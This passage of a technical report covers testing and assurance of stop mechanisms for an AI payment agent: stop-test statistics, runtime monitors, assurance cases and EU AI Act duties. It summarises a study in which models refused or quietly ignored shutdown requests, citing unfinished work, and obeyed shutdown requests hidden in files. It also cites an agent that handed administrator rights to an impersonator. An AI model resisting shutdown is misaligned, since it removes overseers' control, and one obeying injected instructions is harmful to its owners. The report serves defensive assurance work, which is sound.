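Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured how models respond to shutdown requests. They took recordings of agents doing programming work, cut each one off at a selected point, added a shutdown request and gave the result to a model, which could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six versions of the request at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests. Two of the collections were the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the third was SWE-chat, a set of recorded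 sessions with real developers. Models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench (3.6% of tests), followed by SWE-chat (1.4%) and SWE-bench (0.8%).

In a smaller experiment, the team removed the signature check. It also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task, where stopping would be the error. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
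|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check who sent a request, a model that readily obeys its operator may also obey an attacker. The signature check helped most models, but it didn't guarantee compliance. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Models often gave unfinished work as the reason for not complying. When told that its token budget was almost exhausted and that it should terminate, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

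Most non-compliant responses on the two benchmarks contained the next command for the task, with no stated refusal or postponement. An operator who watches only for refusals would miss these responses.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, the estimates averaged 0.79 for SWE-chat, 0.948 for SWE-bench and 0.975 for Terminal-Bench. Real sessions in a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked no more like evaluations than real sessions did, at least to these two models. The study doesn't cover an agent that prevents its operator from sending the shutdown request.

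According to the paper's appendix, a response of "terminate" does not establish that a process has ended. The tests on the two benchmarks ran no task commands, so they could not have revealed a script that kept running or a worker that kept retrying. Their results matter most for a host that passes the stop to the agent as a message and relies on the agent to obey. The assessor can test the payment host's own stop by replacing the model with a script that ignores every message and keeps requesting payments. If the host stops all payments from this script, the stop doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

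### How many stop tests are enough

By the rule of three, if a host passes 300 stop tests without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such stops fail. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If each test takes five minutes because the assessor has to wait for late retries, 300 tests take 25 hours and 30,000 take 104 days. Running the 30,000 tests on ten copies of the host in parallel could take a little over ten days.

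One failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%. The supplier will probably correct the fault and ask the assessor to ignore that test. But the corrected host runs a different program, so its test count restarts at zero.

As with the conformance tests, these limits hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a host always responds the same way, repeating one scripted test 300 times adds almost nothing to the first run. The assessor should vary the moment of the stop, the tools, the load and the state of the payment service, in roughly the proportions expected in use. The assessor should count the tests aimed at vulnerable moments separately, because they are better at finding faults but don't estimate how often an ordinary stop would fail.

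### How often to repeat the test

A stop can break without anyone noticing until someone tests it or needs it. Suppose such a fault arises on average once in ten years and the stop is tested yearly. The chance that a fault arises between two tests is about 10%, and it then remains for half a year on average before the next test. An operator who presses the stop at a random moment therefore has about a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance of finding it broken.

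If faults arise at a rate λ and the tests are a time T apart, the average unavailability is about λT/2, as long as λT is small. With 0.1 faults per year and monthly tests, it is 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4%.

The formula assumes that each test detects every fault and that repair is immediate. If a monthly test detects only 80% of the faults and a full yearly test detects the rest, the average is 0.8 × 0.42% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.3%. A monthly test that stops only an idle agent may detect far fewer than 80%. The faults it misses, such as a worker that no longer receives the stop, would then account for most of the average.

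### Why software strains these formulas

The repeat-test formula was developed for equipment that wears out. A relay can work one month and corrode the next, so testing it regularly makes sense. A software bug is usually present from installation and causes a failure only under certain conditions. A monthly test that never creates those conditions will keep passing. New faults mostly arrive with updates, new tools and changed settings, so one fault in ten years may be a very optimistic estimate for a host that changes every week.

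Duplicating a software stop controller also helps less than duplicating a relay. If two relays each fail independently in 1% of cases, both fail in 0.01%. Two controllers running the same program share its mistakes, so they can fail on the same inputs, and both may still fail in 1% of cases.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, examines whether testing can confirm failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, a typical target for critical aircraft systems. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no practical amount of testing can confirm such a rate. Having separate teams write several versions of the software does not help, because calculations of the benefit assume that the versions fail independently, and confirming this would also take an impractical amount of testing.

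Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if an assessor knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about one half. For example, ten years without a failure would give it about a one-half chance of another ten. Stronger claims need other evidence, and they doubted that any available evidence could support the highest dependability targets.

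A target of one failed stop in 10,000 is modest by comparison, and 30,000 tests are feasible for a small component. On the payment host, running that many tests is less difficult than showing that they resemble real stops and repeating them after each change.

### Emergency shutdown in industry

Chemical plants and refineries have long had to make sure that a rarely used stop will still work. A typical emergency system closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers usually keep it separate from the equipment that controls normal production, so one fault is less likely to disable both. They test the whole chain from the pressure sensor to the valve, because a controller can send the right signal to a valve that has stuck after years in one position.

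A full test can interrupt production, so it may have to wait for planned maintenance. Between full tests, engineers can move the valve part of the way. This partial test detects some faults, such as a stuck valve, but doesn't show that the valve closes tightly. The calculation above with monthly and yearly tests is based on the same reasoning.

The international standard IEC 61508 applies such formulas to random hardware failures. It treats software mistakes as systematic failures and doesn't assign them a rate in the same way. For these, it requires design, review and testing methods that get stricter the more risk the system has to reduce. It also requires people to analyse the effects of a change and check the system again. For systems that are rarely called on, the standard puts an average unavailability of 5% in the lowest of its four safety levels and 0.4% in the next level up, but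 a software supplier can't claim either level from the test interval alone.

Many emergency valves also close by themselves if they lose the air pressure that holds them open against a spring. The payment host could copy this by giving the worker a payment credential that expires after 60 seconds and that only the guard can renew. A stop, a guard crash or a broken connection would then end the renewals. The assessor can test all three by pressing stop, killing the guard and disconnecting the network while a payment is waiting to retry. The worker may still pay until the credential expires, so a deliberate stop should also cancel the credential at the payment company.

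## Keeping the evidence valid and combining it

A stop test describes the host as it was when tested. If an engineer later gives the agent a new tool, that tool may run on a thread that the stop can't interrupt, and the test result doesn't cover it. An assessor has to know which changes invalidate each result and how to combine the results that are still valid.

### Which changes invalidate which checks

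The table shows what the assessor of the payment host must redo after each kind of change. A dash means that the earlier result still stands.

| Change | Proof | Conformance tests | Build and attestation | Search for other routes | Stop tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI model, same tools | – | – | new hash, if it covers the model | – | repeat those that used a live model |
| New tool for the agent | – | – | new hash, if it covers the tools | repeat | repeat |
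| New payment key | – | – | – | repeat | check that a stop also cancels this key |
| New version of a library in the guard | review the assumptions | repeat | new hash | – | repeat |
| New network rule | – | – | – | repeat | repeat, if the stop signal uses the network |
| New guard code | repeat | repeat | new hash | repeat the search for missing checks | repeat |
| Payment company changes its interface | review the assumptions | repeat with the new replies | – | repeat | repeat |
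| Someone finds a fault in the proof checker | recheck | – | – | – | – |
| Someone extracts keys from the signing hardware | – | – | reassess | – | – |

Replacing the AI model leaves most of the evidence valid, because the guard's theorem holds whatever the agent proposes and a blocked connection stays blocked. But it invalidates any result that depended on the old model's behavior. For example, if the only evidence against a bypass is that the agent never attempted one, that evidence doesn't apply to the new model.

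The last three rows apply even when the host has not changed. The Lean kernel fault of July 2026 and the TEE.fail attack both weakened evidence about unchanged machines, so the assessor also has to follow news about the tools and hardware the evidence depends on.

Small risks add up on a host that changes often. A host updated twice a week gets about 100 updates a year. If each update has a 1-in-200 chance of breaking the stop unnoticed, the chance that the stop still works after a year is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

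To catch these changes, the supplier can store each result with the versions, hashes, settings and keys it depended on. A program can then compare that list with the host every night and mark a result as expired if anything differs. The program can't detect some changes, such as somebody creating a key on the payment company's website, so results that those changes could affect also need a maximum age, like the interval between periodic stop tests.

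### Monitoring the rules in service

Runtime verification gathers evidence while the host is in normal use. Trace validation before release compares logs with a whole model, but a runtime monitor usually checks one rule against the trace so far. It returns *violated* if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule, *satisfied* if no continuation could break it, and *undecided* otherwise.

| Rule for the payment host | Can the monitor find it satisfied? | Can the monitor find it violated? | What the monitor must see |
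|---|---|---|---|
| No payment from a run commits after its stop is confirmed | no | yes | confirmations, and payments in the payment company's records |
| The host confirms this particular stop within two seconds | yes | yes | the button press, the confirmation and a clock |
| The host pays each invoice at most once | no | yes | invoice numbers |
| No payment exceeds €5,000 | no | yes | the amount that the payment company received |
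| Every held request eventually gets a decision | no | no | no finite trace is enough, unless the rule sets a deadline |

A monitor can detect violations of all four of Khan's clauses if it observes the commit points. But for most of these rules, a working host can never get a better verdict than *undecided*. If a dashboard shows that verdict in green, the operator may mistake "no violation so far" for a guarantee. A rule may also apply on only a few occasions. If the operator stopped the host 12 times in a year with a payment in progress, and no payment committed afterwards, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence).

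*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Angelo Ferrando, 2026) describes current practice with agents. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, connects monitors to the points where an agent calls tools, updates its state or contacts other agents. At some of these points it can hold an action until the monitors return their results, but at others it can only observe.

Ferrando gives an exact condition for the information a monitor needs. Let obs(t) be the part of a trace t that reaches the monitor, and b(t) the correct answer for that trace. The monitor can always answer correctly only if obs(t) = obs(t′) implies b(t) = b(t′) for every two possible traces t and t′. Suppose the operator approves invoice 17 but the host pays invoice 18. If the monitor receives only "approved" and "paid", no improvement to its logic will let it distinguish this from a correct payment of invoice 17.

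He tested this with an agent that needed approval before sending an incident report. The test contained six reporting requests that the rules forbade and two that they allowed. With the incident numbers, the monitors blocked all six forbidden requests and allowed the other two. Without the numbers, one forbidden report went out because its approval was for another incident. When the monitors received only the calls to the reporting tool, they had no record of any approval and blocked both legitimate reports.

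Filtering can also change what a rule means. One of Ferrando's rules accepts an approval only if it came at most six events earlier, counting only the events that the monitor receives. Removing routine events from the log to save space therefore makes old approvals look recent. A new log filter requires a review of every rule that counts events.

A monitor that can hold an action can also prevent it. Ferrando's proof of this needs much the same conditions as the guard theorem. It also requires the system to handle checks and effects one at a time, so that each check uses the true history. Suppose a run has spent €16,000 of its €20,000 limit and requests two payments of €4,000 at the same moment. If the monitor checks both before either commits, each appears to fit, and the run spends €24,000. The system must also block the action if the monitor fails.

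The rule must also distinguish attempts from effects. A monitor for "the agent never requests an unapproved payment" stays in the violated state after one such request, even if the guard blocked it and no money moved. That lasting verdict is useful in an audit record, but if it also controls the guard, the host will refuse every later payment, including approved ones.

In Ferrando's main experiment, one monitor checked the timing of approvals and another read the text and destination of outgoing reports. Each one alone let two of six forbidden requests through, but not the same two. Together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 allowed requests. Ferrando wrote these action sequences himself and used no language model, so the figures show that the parts work together but don't measure how often a real agent would get past them. The first monitor added only about 0.28 milliseconds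 to a guarded tool call, not counting the time a more complex monitor would need to reach its verdict.

### An assurance case for the payment host

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the argument for it, the evidence behind each step and the known reasons for doubt. The practice comes from safety engineering. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore installations write such cases.

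People can also write a safety case to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had suffered from a general assumption that it was safe because it had flown for decades, and that many of the listed hazards were still unresolved.

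For the payment host, the main claim could be "After the screen confirms a stop, no payment from that run commits." The argument is that this claim holds if the four claims below are true. The percentages are the assessor's judgement of how likely each of the four is to be true.

| Claim | Evidence | Known reason for doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard's code releases nothing after a stop | refinement proof, rerun with a corrected checker | the proof assumes that the lock between threads works | 99% |
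| The running guard comes from that code | reproducible build and attestation | someone with physical access could forge the statement | 99% |
| Every payment passes through the guard | a search for routes, and a failed direct payment from the agent's account | the payment company lists two active keys, and the supplier can explain only one | 70% |
| The worker sends nothing after the confirmation | 300 stop tests at varied moments, with no failure | the tests included no stop during a restart | 99% |

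Since the argument needs all four claims, confidence in the main claim can't exceed 70%, the figure for the weakest. It also can't fall below 100 − (1 + 1 + 30 + 1) = 67%, no matter how the doubts are related. Suppose the supplier spends months extending the proof to machine code and running 30,000 more stop tests, and this raises confidence in the other three claims to 99.99%. Confidence in the main claim still can't exceed 70%, because a better proof about the guard doesn't affect a payment that never reaches it. If the supplier instead traces and cancels the second key, confidence in the third claim might rise to 95%, which would put confidence in the main claim between 92% and 95%.

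The supplier may respond to the doubt about the key by adding more checks of the same kind. Suppose it searches all scripts for payment keys and monitors the network for payments. Each check would miss a stray route 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 1% of the time. But if both rely on one engineer's list of keys and addresses, and errors in that list account for eight of the ten percentage points, both miss the route about 8% of the time, so the second check adds very little. A bank statement would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the list. Ferrando's two monitors complemented each other for the same reason. In one test, the approval monitor received a false label saying a report contained no secret, and the other monitor caught the error by reading the report itself.

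*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), about the software that runs an AI model's tools, shows how to record doubts openly. It divides the stop into five claims and marks three as tested: no tool or model request starts after a stop, open approval requests close, and helper agents stop too. It marks as open the claims that the model later receives a true account of what happened and that the program exits properly after its closing steps. They are open because, according to the list of known faults, the program crashes on exit after a correct stop and skips those steps. On the payment host, a fault like that could lose the record of a payment in progress.

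The same paper reports that one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs and that nobody found the cause. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Further successful runs would lower that figure but would not explain the failure, so the failure should stay in the assurance case as a reason for doubt.

### What official schemes require

A supplier may offer a certificate or a declaration of conformity instead of an assurance case. The value of either depends on what the scheme behind it examined.

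| Scheme | Documents | Proof about the design | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, class A1 | yes | yes, down to a top-level specification | on the product, with a separate decision for each installation |
| Common Criteria, level 7 | yes | yes, between design models but not for the code | on the product |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | yes | no | by the provider before sale, with no prescribed stop test on the deployed host |

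The US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, officially the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, in 1983. Its highest class, A1 ("Verified Design"), required the same functions as the class below and differed mainly in the evidence required. Developers had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal top-level specification, and show that the two agreed, with proof where the tools allowed it. An informal demonstration and tests were enough to link the specification to the program. Class A1 also required controls to ensure customers received exactly the approved version. The rating applied to the product, and the authorities decided separately whether to use the product at a particular site. The criteria dealt with access to classified information, so an A1 rating supports an access claim much better than a stop claim.

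The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book in 1999. Their seven assurance levels measure how rigorously evaluators checked a product's claims, not how secure the product is. Levels 6 and 7 require formal methods. Beckert, Bruns and Grebing explain in their 2010 discussion paper *Mind the Gap* that developers write a security policy, a functional specification and a design, and show that each agrees with the one above it. Nobody has to prove that the code follows the design. Tests of the product are compulsory, but the test cases don't need a formal connection to the models. They quote critics who called this "testing the paperwork".

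Mondex, an electronic purse on a smart card, reached the top level of an earlier European certification scheme with hand-written proofs about its design, but its evaluators did not verify the code. Other researchers later rewrote the protocol and proved the new code correct. Their proof does not show whether the original card followed its design. Very few products were certified at such a high level. In 2010, Beckert and colleagues counted three hardware devices and no software products that had reached level 6 or above.

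They suggest that proof about the code could replace functional testing. That is risky, because most of the faults in verified systems described earlier were in places the proofs didn't cover. The paper concerns version 3.1 of the criteria, and a new edition appeared in 2022, so an assessor should check which edition a certificate names. As with VIPER, the assessor should also check whether the evaluation covered the stop. The security features the evaluators examined are listed in a public document called the Security Target.

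### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider must write detailed technical documentation, assess conformity or have an outside body assess it, and declare the result before the system goes into service. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so evidence can expire under the Act.

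These duties do not apply yet. Their postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Paying a company's own invoices isn't a listed use. But the company can become the provider of a high-risk system if it uses the same agent to sift job applications. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, regulators would assess agents as one system if they work together for such a purpose.

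Harmonised standards are meant to set out how providers can comply with the Act, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives their late preparation as one reason for changing it. The first, EN 18286, has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that it covers the provider's quality management under Article 17. According to the European Commission's request for the standards, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply only with the requirements that standard covers, so following EN 18286 creates no presumption that the stop button works.

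The human oversight standard, the one closest to Article 14, was still a draft in September 2026, when the German standards body DIN published *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A related draft on logging, which would matter for runtime monitors, went out for comment in May, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026). In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are written.

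### What a legal duty to stop presupposes

The legal scholar Oren Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that Article 14 requires a provider to build the stop but leaves open who may order it, on what evidence, and what happens if it fails. Of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed, seven contain binding requirements about stopping.

He also examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found no stop in about 80% of them. When somebody could have intervened in an incident involving an agent, they mostly lacked the technical means. Two language models from different companies coded the incidents independently, but both relied on the same database. That database is also less likely to include harm that a stop prevented, so the 80% probably overstates how often stops are missing.

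Perez argues that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. A model's output has no effect until a program carries it out, and people can halt that program by ordinary means, such as cancelling a credential or closing a connection. Perez also cites a documented case of a risk that came up in the tests of live models, that an agent will obey a false shutdown request. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

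Each host needs its own definition of "safe state". If the payment host halts after sending a payment but before recording it, the next run may pay the same invoice again. A safe state for this host could be one in which every payment either has committed and been recorded or can no longer commit.

The law may also require a more selective stop than the system can perform. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't restore full access until 1 July. An operator of the payment host could face the same problem if a court froze payments to one supplier and the host could only stop all payments at once.
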